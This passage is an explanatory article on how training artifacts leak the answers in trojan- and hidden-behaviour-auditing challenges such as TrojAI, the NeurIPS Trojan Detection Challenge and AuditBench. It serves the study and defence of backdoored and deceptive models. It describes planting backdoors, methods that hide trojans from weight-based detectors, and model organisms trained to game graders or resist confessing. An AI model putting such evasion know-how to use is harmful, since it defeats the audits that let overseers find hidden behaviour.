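# Ground-truth leakage in model-auditing challenges: how training artifacts give away planted behaviours

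## How model-auditing challenges work and how their answers can leak

A model-auditing challenge tests how well people or programs can find hidden behaviour in a neural network. Organisers train a behaviour into the network (the planted behaviour), keep a private record of what they did (the ground truth), and ask auditors to identify the behaviour. But a network with a planted behaviour has a different training history from one without. It may have trained for longer, on different files, or on a different day, and any of these differences can leave a trace. An auditor who spots the trace gets the right answer without showing any ability to find hidden behaviour.

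### Why auditors practise on planted behaviours

If an auditor reports that a deployed model has no hidden objective, nobody knows for certain whether there is none or the auditor missed it. Planting an objective provides clear criteria for judging the auditor's answer, which is the reason Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) gives for deliberately training a flawed model.

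Researchers call a model trained to have a known flaw a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), a group at Anthropic argued for building such models, partly to check which techniques catch or reduce deception in models that researchers had made deceptive. A talk from the same company, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, compares the work to mouse studies, in which a laboratory produces an example of a disease in order to understand it. If the mice got the disease by injection, a diagnostic test could appear to work by detecting the needle mark, then fail on patients. An auditing technique could likewise detect traces of the training that planted a flaw instead of the flaw itself.

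### Sorting clean networks from trojaned ones

In one kind of challenge, auditors receive many neural networks and must identify which contain a trojan. A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern, word or phrase. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a red polygon on a traffic sign that makes the network mistake one sign for another. The network works normally when the polygon is absent, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the trojan.

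The largest effort of this kind was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the test team built 19,264 networks, ranging from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters. Roughly half were trojaned, meaning they had a planted behaviour, and the rest were clean. The scenario was a customer who buys a model and cannot see how the supplier trained it. Competing teams received a set of labelled networks, built a detector, and sent it to government computers, which ran it on networks the teams had never seen. For each network, the detector returned a probability that it was trojaned.

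The Trojan Detection Challenge, held in 2022 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, was set up in much the same way. Its detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*). In other tracks, participants had to reconstruct details of a trojan or build trojans that existing detectors would miss.

Organisers of these contests rely on two measures. The attack success rate (ASR) confirms that a trojan works by measuring the share of triggered inputs on which it produces its intended effect. Contestants who built their own trojans in 2022 had to exceed 97%. The AUC measures the detector, and is the chance that it scores a random trojaned model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. TrojAI originally ranked teams by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes severely, but switched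 to AUC after teams had spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to suit the formula. AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the models, so it doesn't show why a ranking is right.

Most detectors use either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis classifies a model from its parameters alone, without running it. Typically, the auditor computes simple statistics for each layer (the mean, the spread, the largest value), then trains a classifier on labelled examples of clean and trojaned networks. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that activates a suspected trojan. It uses the network's gradients to alter ordinary inputs step by step until the output changes class. If this succeeds, the auditor has a candidate trigger to test on new inputs. Weight analysis gives only a probability, not a trigger, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge, which makes it harder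 to notice when a correct answer was reached for the wrong reason. Inversion can produce false alarms because a badly trained network can also misclassify inputs in a consistent way.

### Questioning a single language model

In the other format, auditors get a single language model and must explain in words what is wrong with it. In Anthropic's exercise, a red team trained a model to have a planted behaviour and worked behind a strict information barrier. Four auditing teams, called blue teams, knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. Some could read a sample of the training data and one could not. The red team then graded their written explanations.

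Results from a single model are weak evidence of how well an auditing method works, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Across these models they planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI agent investigates each model and then makes ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A separate classifier checks whether any guess matches the ground truth.

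### What leakage means

Data miners encountered this problem long before anyone audited a language model. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the prediction target that should not be legitimately available. A clue that is easy to find and highly predictive is still legitimate unless it would be missing, or would mean something else, in the situation the exercise represents.

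Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), who won the breast-cancer contest of KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining competition, analysed a leak in its data in *Breast Cancer Identification*. The data included images from 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Patient ID numbers should have been meaningless, yet 36% of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000 had cancer, against 1.7% of the 1,044 with numbers above 4,000,000. The organisers later explained that they had pooled examples from different periods to get more positive cases. The winners disclosed that they had used the ID numbers.

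They also tested whether deleting the ID numbers would have stopped the leak. Using only the image regions that were not cancerous, they tried to predict the patient's ID group from the 117 image features. This worked for two of the four groups, with AUCs of 0.865 and 0.75. The images themselves contained information about where they came from, so every contestant had probably gained from the leak without knowing it.

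Leakage also affects published science. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, surveyed reports of leakage and related errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. They re-examined civil war prediction themselves, and the claimed advantage of complex models over decades-old statistical methods disappeared once they corrected the leaks, which nobody could have caught by reading the papers.

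In an auditing challenge, the ground truth is the answer the auditor is trying to find. Leakage is information about that answer that reaches the auditor through the way the organisers built the challenge. A training artifact is a trace that the process of producing a model leaves in its weights, activations, files or data. An artifact is harmless if clean and trojaned models share it. If only one group has it, auditors can use it as a shortcut to the right answer, relying on how the challenge was built instead of the skill the challenge is meant to test.

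### Three channels

Leaks through the weights and activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes an input) are the hardest to prevent, because auditors need access to the network. A longer training run, a different learning rate or a different starting point will change the parameters whether or not there is a trojan. Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, made their trojaned networks by training clean ones further, while penalising differences from the clean ones. In TrojAI, classifying models by their weights was easier when the organisers had fine-tuned every model in a round from the same public reference model, because an auditor could then look at what had changed.

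Answers can leak outside the model itself, through files and scores. If organisers produce the two groups of models on separate occasions, the files may differ in name, size or date. Scores leak information more slowly, over repeated submissions. TrojAI teams could submit a detector about every twelve hours, and Reese and colleagues saw that a team could keep adjusting its detector to raise its score on the hidden test set, "a sort of manual gradient ascent". They held back a further set of models to measure the effect.

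The training data may also contain the answer. Some organisers plant a behaviour by training the model on synthetic documents, which are machine-written texts meant to give it particular beliefs. These texts have to describe the behaviour, so an auditor who finds them can read the answer, as three of the four teams in Anthropic's game in effect did.

### Behaviour clues and production clues

A trace can match the ground truth for two reasons. It may be a behaviour clue, which results from the behaviour itself and would also appear in a model with the same behaviour made by someone else. Or it may be a production clue, which results only from how the organisers made this particular set of models.

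At least one pattern in the weights is a good candidate for a behaviour clue. Reese and colleagues describe trojans whose trigger sends every input to one target class. That class has to accept a much wider range of internal features than the other classes do. In networks whose last features are never negative, which includes most common designs, the target class's row of the final layer therefore accumulates positive weights. This argument is based on what the trojan does, without reference to how the network was trained. It gives less reason to expect the same pattern from a trigger that works on only one source class.

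Most clues come without such an argument, so the auditor needs to test whether the clue still separates the groups when the clean models get the same training. The auditor also needs to check whether it still appears when someone else plants the behaviour in a different way.

Suppose an organiser trains clean models for 10 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and trojaned models for 12, and that longer training increases the overall size of the weights but the trojan does not affect it. The weight norm, a single number for that size, averages 5.0 in the clean models and 5.4 in the trojaned ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. An auditor labels every model with a norm above 5.2 as trojaned. This threshold lies two standard deviations from either average, so if the norms in each group follow a bell curve, the rule sorts about 98% of the models correctly,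 with an AUC of about 0.998, even though it detects only the two extra epochs of training.

Now the organiser trains the clean models for 12 epochs as well. Both groups' norms centre on 5.4, so the rule flags nearly every model. The AUC falls to 0.5, and no threshold can separate the groups because their distributions coincide. The new clean models are matched controls, meaning they go through the same training steps as the trojaned models except for the planted behaviour. The rule also fails the other check. If a rival team plants the same trojan in 10 epochs, its models have norms near 5.0 and the auditor passes almost all of them as clean.

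Real clues may well combine effects of the planted behaviour with effects of differences in training. If the trojan in the same example adds 0.05 to the norm and the extra epochs add 0.35, the AUC in the original challenge is still 0.998, but it drops to about 0.64 when the models are trained for equal epochs. The behaviour therefore does leave a weak clue, but its strength can't be inferred from the original score.

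Matching is harder in practice than in an invented example. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies how fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can make a language model misbehave more widely. All but one of its harmful training sets are paired with a control set that has the same prompts, domain and format and differs only in the completions (the answers the model learns to give). Most of the control models barely changed, but one shifted by 0.275 on the study's average measure after training on secure code, while no other control shifted by more than 0.090. Part of the apparent effect of insecure code in that model may therefore come from training on code in general.

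Auditors who work by conversation also need controls. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports ten attacks meant to make a model reveal its hidden behaviour, with 100 responses per model for each attack. An AI judge found signs of the behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the model organisms and the controls, so without the controls, the hits would have counted as successful audits.

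The other check is to plant the behaviour another way, and Sheshadri and colleagues offer the most direct comparison. For each behaviour, they trained some models on chat transcripts demonstrating it and others on synthetic documents about it. The agent's best tool, which has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, led to a correct guess in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models. Its gains on the demonstration-trained models were modest, and largely disappeared after the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. The behaviours were nominally the same, so much of the tool's success probably came from the documents, unless the two methods planted the behaviours at different strengths.

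Sometimes a model shows a behaviour on the same kinds of prompts that were used to train it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a detector that looks for the kinds of input on which a model hides something. One of its test models had learned to game its graders through reinforcement learning almost entirely on prompts about grading. If the detector flags such prompts, it may have found the disposition to cheat or only the kind of prompt used in training, and the paper acknowledges that the two are hard to separate. A control model given the same reinforcement learning on the same prompts, but with a reward that cheating could not raise, would help to separate them.

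## TrojAI competition results: telling trojaned networks apart by their weights

In several TrojAI rounds, detectors separated clean from trojaned networks almost perfectly without running them. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the simplest, a linear classifier whose only input is the weights. The paper also reports a small puzzle that shows why we can't tell from a good score what a detector has found.

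Huster and colleagues tested whether trojaned image classifiers from round 11 of TrojAI had larger weights than clean ones, since a trojaned network has to react strongly to a small trigger. They measured the weights with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The average norms of clean and trojaned networks overlapped heavily, and classifying the networks by average norm gave an accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the separate norm of every tensor in each network (a tensor is a block of weights, such as the matrix that connects two layers). The forest classified new networks with an accuracy of 0.64.

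Both results can be true at once. Suppose the norms of two layers are both 5.0 in clean networks, but 5.1 and 4.9 in trojaned ones. The average is 5.0 in both groups, but the difference between the layers separates them. A trojan might produce this difference, but so might a different learning rate or a later stopping point, and the accuracy of 0.64 fits either explanation equally well. Huster and colleagues acknowledge that they had no strong justification for why the norms worked.

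### Reducing millions of weights to a thousand

Their own detector drops the norms and uses individual weights. It lays all the weights of a network end to end in one long list and treats each position in the list as a feature. This requires networks with the same architecture, so that position 5,000 refers to the same connection in each of them. Logistic regression then multiplies every weight by a coefficient, adds up the results and a constant to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) that the network is trojaned. Training picks the coefficients that minimise the average of this loss over the labelled networks:

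−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *y* is 1 for a trojaned network and 0 for a clean one. The loss on a trojaned network is 0.11 if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the classifier gives it 0.1.

A network may have tens or hundreds of millions of weights, but TrojAI released only about a hundred labelled networks per architecture, or fewer, so Huster and colleagues discard nearly all the weights. They train a separate classifier on each tensor, test it on held-out labelled networks, and keep the 25 tensors that do best. Testing each tensor separately keeps large tensors from dominating the selection, since a normalisation layer with 64 values may be more informative than an embedding matrix with 20 million. They then measure how well each weight in those 25 tensors separates trojaned from clean networks, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from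 0.5 in either direction.

Some of those weights will seem to separate clean from trojaned networks by chance. With 48 networks of each kind and 20 million weights unrelated to the trojans or to each other, about 1,000 weights would still have an AUC above 0.74 or below 0.26. These chance differences don't carry over to new networks, so they can't explain high scores on TrojAI's hidden test sets. A difference in how the organisers trained the two groups does carry over, as long as the test networks were produced the same way.

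Huster and colleagues take two further steps that change what the classifier can use. They divide each tensor by its standard deviation, which removes differences in overall size, and they subtract the weights of the public reference model. After the division, an auditor could no longer use larger weights as a sign of longer training, but longer training can also change the pattern of the weights, which the division preserves.

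Subtracting the reference model's weights doesn't by itself affect whether a linear rule can separate clean and trojaned networks, since it shifts every network by the same amount. It helps when each tensor is then divided by its standard deviation. If a weight is 0.500 in the reference model, 0.501 in a clean model and 0.503 in a trojaned one, the original value is far larger than the change. After subtraction, the standard deviation measures how far fine-tuning moved the tensor, and dividing by it leaves the pattern of movement. Subtracting the reference model raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10 and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15.

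### Sorting the weights

Networks trained from random starting weights pose another problem, because the order of their hidden units (the units between input and output) is arbitrary. For example, a network with one input and two hidden units might multiply the input by 2 for the first unit and by −1 for the second, with each unit changing negative results to zero. If the output is 3 times the first unit plus 5 times the second, an input of 1 gives 6 and an input of −1 gives 5.

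Swapping the two units changes the first-layer weights to (−1, 2) and the output weights to (5, 3). The network still turns 1 into 6 and −1 into 5, and its outputs for all other inputs are also unchanged. But a classifier that compares the first weight of each network compares 2 with −1, a large difference that has no effect on the output.

Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the values in each tensor from smallest to largest. Both versions of the tiny network then become (−1, 2) and (3, 5). If a trojan raised the 2 to 2.6, the change would appear in the second position whatever the order of the units. But sorting leaves the classifier with only the distribution of weights in each tensor, and discards the information about which weights belong together. For example, a network with first-layer weights (2, −1) and output weights (5, 3) has the same sorted values, yet it turns an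 input of 1 into 10.

The 2022 NeurIPS challenge was a good test for sorting because its networks started from random weights. Only 250 networks per task had public labels, so Huster and colleagues repeatedly held out a tenth of them and averaged the AUCs. They ran the same comparison on round 11 of TrojAI, whose networks started from public models.

| Networks | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
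|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, MNIST (handwritten digits) | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| NeurIPS, CIFAR-10 (photographs) | random | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| NeurIPS, CIFAR-100 (photographs) | random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| NeurIPS, GTSRB (traffic signs) | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | public model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | public model | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | public model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

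Sorting improved detection from near-random to good on the digits and traffic signs. It made detection worse in round 11, where fine-tuning had presumably left the hidden units in the public model's order, so their positions still carried information. How much worse is uncertain, because the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on the official round 11 leaderboard.

The CIFAR-100 result is odd because unsorted weights shouldn't separate the groups perfectly if the order of the units is arbitrary. They could if nearly every weight in some tensor had shifted in the same direction, since any one of those weights would then be a clue. Huster and colleagues don't explain the result. Such a shift could come from the trojan or from the extra training that the trojaned networks in this challenge received.

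### Scores by round

A TrojAI team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley also worked from weights alone. According to Reese and colleagues, it added several norms to the simple layer statistics described earlier, along with measures of shape such as kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme. The team also used singular values, which describe how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. Its classifier used decision-tree methods. None of these statistics depends on the order of the hidden units, so the team did not need sorting.

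The table gives AUCs for the linear classifier without sorting, for the ICSI statistics, and for the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues found on the leaderboard.

| Round | Task | Labelled networks | Linear classifier | ICSI statistics | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | object detection | 144 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | image classification | 288 | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
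| 13 | object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16 | reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

ICSI also scored 0.99 in two rounds on malware detectors (12 and 17) and 0.72 in a third (18). The method took only about ten minutes to evaluate all the networks in round 14, but 34 hours in round 13, where the team extracted far more features. Huster and colleagues point out that they ran the same method in every round, while most of their rivals tuned theirs to each one.

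Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, which AUC doesn't measure. A detector that assigns every network a 50% probability of being trojaned gets a cross-entropy of 0.69. The linear classifier also got 0.69 in round 16, despite an AUC of 0.89, so it ranked the networks well but gave poor probabilities. In round 13 it got 1.14, which is worse than assigning 50% every time. It was confident and often wrong, as one would expect if it had learned a rule that held for the labelled networks but not for the hidden ones.

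### Why a common starting point makes detection easier

Reese and colleagues explain that a shared reference model helps weight analysis because fine-tuning changes a network's weights only a little. Networks trained from scratch start with different random weights and end up far apart. TrojAI's organisers therefore trained from scratch when they could, but this was too expensive for language models, and they also used public models for object detection. Trigger inversion, unlike weight analysis, worked better on networks trained from scratch.

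Whether this help counts as leakage depends on the situation the challenge represents. TrojAI's organisers imagined an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads the result under a similar name. A real auditor could download the same public model and subtract it, so using the reference model is fair. But the auditor would not have a hundred labelled models from the same attacker, and without them neither the linear classifier nor the ICSI method could be trained.

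Subtracting the reference model's weights also makes it easier to find traces of how the models were made. If the organisers fine-tuned clean and trojaned models differently, subtraction removes the large part of the weights that the models share and exposes that difference.

Random starting weights didn't always make detection hard. The reinforcement-learning networks in round 14 had no common starting model, yet the unsorted classifier achieved an AUC of 1.00. One possible reason is that only the hidden units can be in a different order in each network. Inputs and outputs have fixed positions (one output always means "turn left", for example), so the weights connected to them can still be compared across networks.

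### The failure in round 13

NIST, the US standards institute that ran TrojAI's test server, describes the round 13 networks on its data page, *object-detection-feb2023*. They were much more varied than those in round 10, with three architectures instead of two. Some were trained on street scenes with artificial traffic signs pasted in, others on aerial photographs. A trigger could make the network mislabel an object, miss it, put its box in the wrong place or report an object that wasn't there. The organisers also put ineffective triggers into the inputs of clean models, so the presence of a trigger alone didn't reveal which models were trojaned.

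Huster and colleagues attribute their failure in round 13 to the labelled and hidden networks having different distributions and triggers. A shortage of examples is a less convincing explanation. Round 13 had about 40 labelled networks per architecture, and the method generally needs about 50, but round 15 also had 40 and the AUC there was 0.97.

The organisers also deliberately gave the round 13 networks more spare capacity than those trained on COCO, the large photograph collection behind round 10, as Majurski (2023) announced in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*. When a network's task is easy, a trojan can spread over the many weights the task hardly uses without disturbing anything. If the task uses all the weights, the trojan has to alter some of those, and the changes should be easier to see. If that is right, round 13 would have been hard for weight analysis even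 without a change in distribution.

Other results weakly support the same conclusion. In round 9, a set of language tasks, Huster and colleagues enlarged the training set to give each of nine classifiers enough examples, and got an average AUC of 0.77. On the hardest task, question answering, the detector did better on the less complex networks than on RoBERTa, the most complex. The ICSI team held the dataset and trigger type fixed and found that accuracy fell as networks grew. But Reese and colleagues warn that larger networks also yield more features, which require more labelled examples, and that different architectures are hard to compare. An artifact of how the networks were made would also become harder to learn under those conditions, so the trend doesn't show that the detectors were picking up the trojan itself.

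A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts won the round with a score of 0.926, using a trigger-inversion program called ODSCAN. The program searches for a patch that, when placed on or near an object, makes the network misidentify it, for example by reporting a cat as a dog. It restricts the patch to polygons, the shape of the actual triggers, then checks how often the finished patch works and how confident the network is. It can still misjudge a network, because some patches fool even an untampered network more than half the time. But because ODSCAN tests the network's behaviour, its results should depend less on whether the hidden networks came from the same process as the labelled ones.

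Reese and colleagues make a similar point about round 10, in which ODSCAN scored 0.951. They note that the round's two architectures and single dataset favoured detectors trained on labelled networks. Uniform networks make a good training set for a detector, whether the clue it learns comes from the trojan or from how the networks were produced. Uniformity also makes it likely that a difference in how trojaned and clean networks were produced will look the same in every trojaned network.

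Round 13 is therefore evidence against the linear classifier having found a universal sign of trojans. It doesn't show that the earlier scores were spurious, because the ICSI statistics still scored 0.75, so the weights contained some usable information, and the organisers had varied the tasks, triggers and spare capacity all at once.

### A pattern that follows from the trojan

The best case for a trace caused by the trojan itself comes from Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*. They worked out in advance what a trojan that sends every input to one target class should do to the last layer, the result introduced earlier as a likely behaviour clue. The last layer has one row of weights per class, and the network picks the class whose row gives the highest score when multiplied by the features *z* from the layer before. During training, the row for class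 *i* changes by

η (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) *z*

averaged over the examples, where η is the learning rate, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the example's label is *i* and 0 otherwise, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the network gives to class *i*. The bracket is positive only for examples with the label *i*. In most common designs *z* is never negative. Each row therefore gains weight from examples of its own class and loses weight from all the others.

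Poisoned examples come from every class but are all labelled as the target class. Each one adds weight to the target's row, on top of what the row gains from the target's own examples, so the row's average should end up higher than those of the other rows.

Fields and colleagues look for such a row by averaging the weights in each row, then dividing the gap between the highest and second-highest averages by the gap between the highest and the lowest. Suppose the averages for seven rows of an eight-class network range from −0.010 to −0.002, and the eighth is 0.012. The ratio is 0.014/0.022, or 0.64, which is above 0.468, the standard threshold for identifying an outlier among eight values with 90% confidence.

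This test compares rows within a single network, so in principle it needs no labelled networks, though the thresholds for the figures below came from labelled ones. Longer training or a higher learning rate may enlarge the weights in general, but neither would obviously make one row larger than the others. On 174 trojaned and 502 clean TrojAI networks, the test missed 2% of the networks with polygon triggers and falsely flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It was weaker on triggers that apply a colour filter to the whole image. For those, the paper's table gives a miss rate of 16% at a false-alarm rate of 9%, although its text gives a miss rate of 2%.

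Fields and colleagues also ran approximate versions of both checks that separate behaviour clues from production clues. They trained two clean traffic-sign networks and two trojaned ones with different target classes, keeping all other conditions identical. Only the trojaned networks had an outlying row, and in both it was the target class's row. One target class had 210 ordinary training examples and the other had 2,250, so the number of examples per class is unlikely to have caused the outlier. The test also separated 20 clean traffic-sign networks from 40 trojaned ones without error.

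The test was also run on outside networks, released by the creators of TrojanNN, an attack that constructs its trigger from an already trained network. The pattern appeared in the face-recognition and speech-recognition networks. The test missed the trojan in an age-recognition network, where the target's row had risen compared with a clean version, but from such a low starting point that it didn't stand out. An auditor with only the trojaned network could not have seen the rise.

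A trojan doesn't have to leave this trace. When Fields and colleagues added a training penalty for any gap between the target's row and the average, the outlier disappeared. The networks' accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and the trigger's success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%, which are small losses for an attacker. The penalty also left a new trace, a cluster of weights that had all shifted to the same small negative value.

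The pattern hasn't appeared in every kind of network either. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) looked for it in models that check programs for defects. In one experiment, fine-tuning could change only the final layer, so any effect should have been concentrated there. The trojans worked on more than 60% of triggered inputs, but the weights of the target class showed no major shift. The argument from the training formula is sound for the networks it describes, but it doesn't support a classifier that scores well at detecting trojans in question-answering or reinforcement-learning networks.

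### New triggers and new seeds

Huster and colleagues also tested whether their classifier could detect trojans with a trigger it had not been trained on. They trained 400 networks from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures. Some were clean, some had a trojan triggered by a checkerboard pattern, and some had one triggered by a watermark. The trojaned networks were as accurate as the clean ones on ordinary pictures, and both triggers worked every time. The researchers trained the classifier on clean networks and networks with one trigger, then tested whether it could tell networks with the other trigger from a different set of clean ones.

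The AUC ranged from 0.83 to 1.0 with sorting and from 0.45 to 0.63 without it, so the sorted classifier had learned more than the imprint of one particular trigger. It may have learned what trojans have in common, but the same team made all the networks, and the test changed only the trigger. If the poisoned networks also differed from the clean ones in some other aspect of training, that difference would have helped the classifier with both triggers. The paper reports the accuracy and success rate of each group but not the number of training steps. The lowest score, for fully connected networks when the classifier was trained on the watermark trigger and tested on the checkerboard, suggests that the trigger influenced some of the features. A classifier relying only on a training difference common to both sets should have worked about equally well in both directions.

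Recent work on language models has the same gap. Many people now share fine-tuned models as LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights that the user adds to an unchanged public model. An adapter contains only the difference from the reference model, so the auditor doesn't have to compute it. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute 20 statistics from a single layer of each adapter and feed them to logistic regression. For each of three model families, they trained the detector on 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters, and it correctly classified all 100 test adapters, half of them trojaned.

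They argue that a simple rule linking a trigger to a response concentrates the adapter's changes in a few directions. This is plausible, and would mean that the clue comes from the planted behaviour. However, the test adapters used the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates as the training adapters, and differed in their random seeds. The most informative statistic also varied by model family. Kurtosis alone had an average AUC of 0.98 on Llama but only 0.79 on Gemma, where the entropy of the singular values did best. A perfect score here means that the detector can identify new adapters made by the same procedure as the ones it was trained on.

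*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) comes closer to using matched controls. Its adapters turn a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a filter for malicious prompts. All started with the same 546 training examples and the same settings, including a limit of 200 training steps. The trojaned adapters got a few extra examples, which labelled malicious prompts as harmless when they referred to a technical standard. With 25 such examples, the trigger worked every time. One statistic, the variation in weight norms across the adapter's parts, perfectly separated clean from trojaned adapters.

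Unequal training length can't easily explain the difference in norms, so the extra examples probably caused it. It's less clear that the malicious behaviour was responsible, because learning any additional rule might produce the same change. Testing this would require training clean adapters with 25 extra examples of a harmless rule.

The clue was also specific to the model. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the AUC of the same statistic fell to 0.65, because the random seed affected the norms more than the poisoned examples did. That figure is rough because there were only four clean adapters, and some of the trojaned ones had as few as three poisoned examples. On a small Llama model, the statistic's AUC was 0.56, while the average norm separated the six available adapters perfectly. Even on the original model, a threshold set for one adapter size missed every trojaned adapter of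 a smaller size and flagged every clean one of a larger size. Lelle's other detector, which runs the model on inputs with various prefixes and looks for changed answers, worked on the larger Qwen model with its threshold unchanged.

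## The NeurIPS Trojan Detection Challenges: attempts to remove easy clues

The organisers of the two Trojan Detection Challenges, held at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023, tried to plant trojans that were hard to find. According to the 2022 challenge's website, early research suggested that standard trojans might be easy to detect. The organisers therefore changed the usual way of planting them. The changes defeated several well-known detectors in 2022, but the winning teams still told clean and trojaned networks apart almost perfectly. In 2023, entrants could make a language model produce all its planted outputs, but nobody recovered the triggers that the organisers had used.

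### The 2022 tracks

The detection track, with its 3,000 networks, was one of four. Two others used 2,000 networks each, all of them trojaned. Entrants predicted each trojan's target label in one track and the trigger's location and shape in the other. In the evasive-trojans track, entrants built trojaned networks themselves. A final round tested detectors on 1,000 new networks made with a method from that track. Mazeika and colleagues had announced more than 6,000 networks and eventually trained 8,000.

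All the networks classified small images, such as handwritten digits or traffic signs. A patch trigger was a small rectangle of random pixels at a fixed place in the image, and a blended trigger was a faint noise pattern over the whole image. Each trojaned network classified every image with its trigger as a single target class, which the organisers picked at random for each network.

### The detectors that the trojans had to beat

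MNTD, short for Meta Neural Trojan Detection, learns from a population of networks labelled clean or trojaned. It feeds the same *k* inputs, called queries, to every network and joins the outputs into one list. A small classifier then turns the list into a probability that the network is trojaned. In its simplest form the calculation is

*p* = σ(*w* · [*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₖ)] + *b*)

where *f* is the network under test, *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the queries, *w* and *b* are the classifier's coefficients, and σ is the function that logistic regression uses to convert a score into a probability. Training adjusts the queries as well as the coefficients, so MNTD gradually finds the inputs on which the two groups respond most differently. Nothing in this procedure ties the difference to a trojan. If the trojaned networks are more confident only because they trained for longer, MNTD can learn queries that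 bring out the extra confidence.

Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion, which searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign inputs to a given class. It repeats this for every class and flags the network if one class needs a much smaller patch than the others. Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) raises the activity of individual neurons and looks for any that push the output towards one class whatever the input. Neither method needs a labelled population of networks.

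The organisers added their own detector, described on the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page. It stamps random triggers on ordinary images, averages the network's predictions, and calculates the entropy of the average, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. Suppose a confident ten-class network sees equal numbers of images from each class. If the random triggers have no effect, the average prediction is 10% for every class and the entropy is 2.30. If they set off the trojan on half the images, the average is 55% for the target class and 5% for each of the others, and the entropy falls to 1.68. This detector catches trojans with low specificity, meaning that unintended triggers can also set them off.

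### How the organisers hid their trojans

An attacker would ordinarily train a network from scratch on data that includes some triggered images with the wrong label, but the organisers, as mentioned earlier, trained clean networks further. According to Chinese-language reading notes on their companion paper, *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* (2023), the method minimises a sum of three losses:

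*L* = *L*(task) + *L*(trojan) + *L*(evasion)

The task loss keeps the network accurate on ordinary images, and the trojan loss makes it output the target label when the trigger is present. The evasion loss is new, and its main term penalises the distance between the trojaned network and the clean network it started from, in both parameters and outputs.

The reasoning behind that term uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the members of one population must be moved to turn it into another. Moving each trojaned network back to its own clean starting point is one way to do this, but not necessarily the shortest, so the average length of those moves is an upper limit on the distance between the populations. Shrinking that average brings the trojaned networks as a group closer to the clean ones.

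The organisers used a second term, for specificity, to train the trojaned network to copy its clean starting network on images with the wrong trigger, including its mistakes. Earlier methods trained the network to label these images correctly, but clean networks sometimes misclassify them, so a network that always got them right would look unusual.

Two populations of networks can be close and still be distinguishable. Suppose an auditor computes 100 independent statistics for each network, and planting the trojan raises each statistic by 0.3 standard deviations. Any single statistic gives an AUC of only 0.58, but adding up all 100 gives 0.98, because the small shifts accumulate faster than the noise. The notes report that the matching term produced a coordinated pattern like this. As a result, a logistic regression on summary statistics of the parameters easily detected the trojans.

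That is a production clue because it comes from a term the organisers added to hide the trojan, not from what the trojan does. Fields and colleagues had a similar problem when their penalty on one trace in the final layer created another.

The companion paper's remedy is a randomisation term that pushes each network's statistics in a different random direction. If the trojan raised some of the 100 statistics and lowered others, in a different random pattern for each network, the sum of the statistics would give an AUC of about 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues left this term out of the baseline that entrants in the evasive-trojans track had to beat. They also don't mention it when describing the detection track's networks, only the losses for similarity and specificity.

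### Building trojans to fool a detector that has studied them

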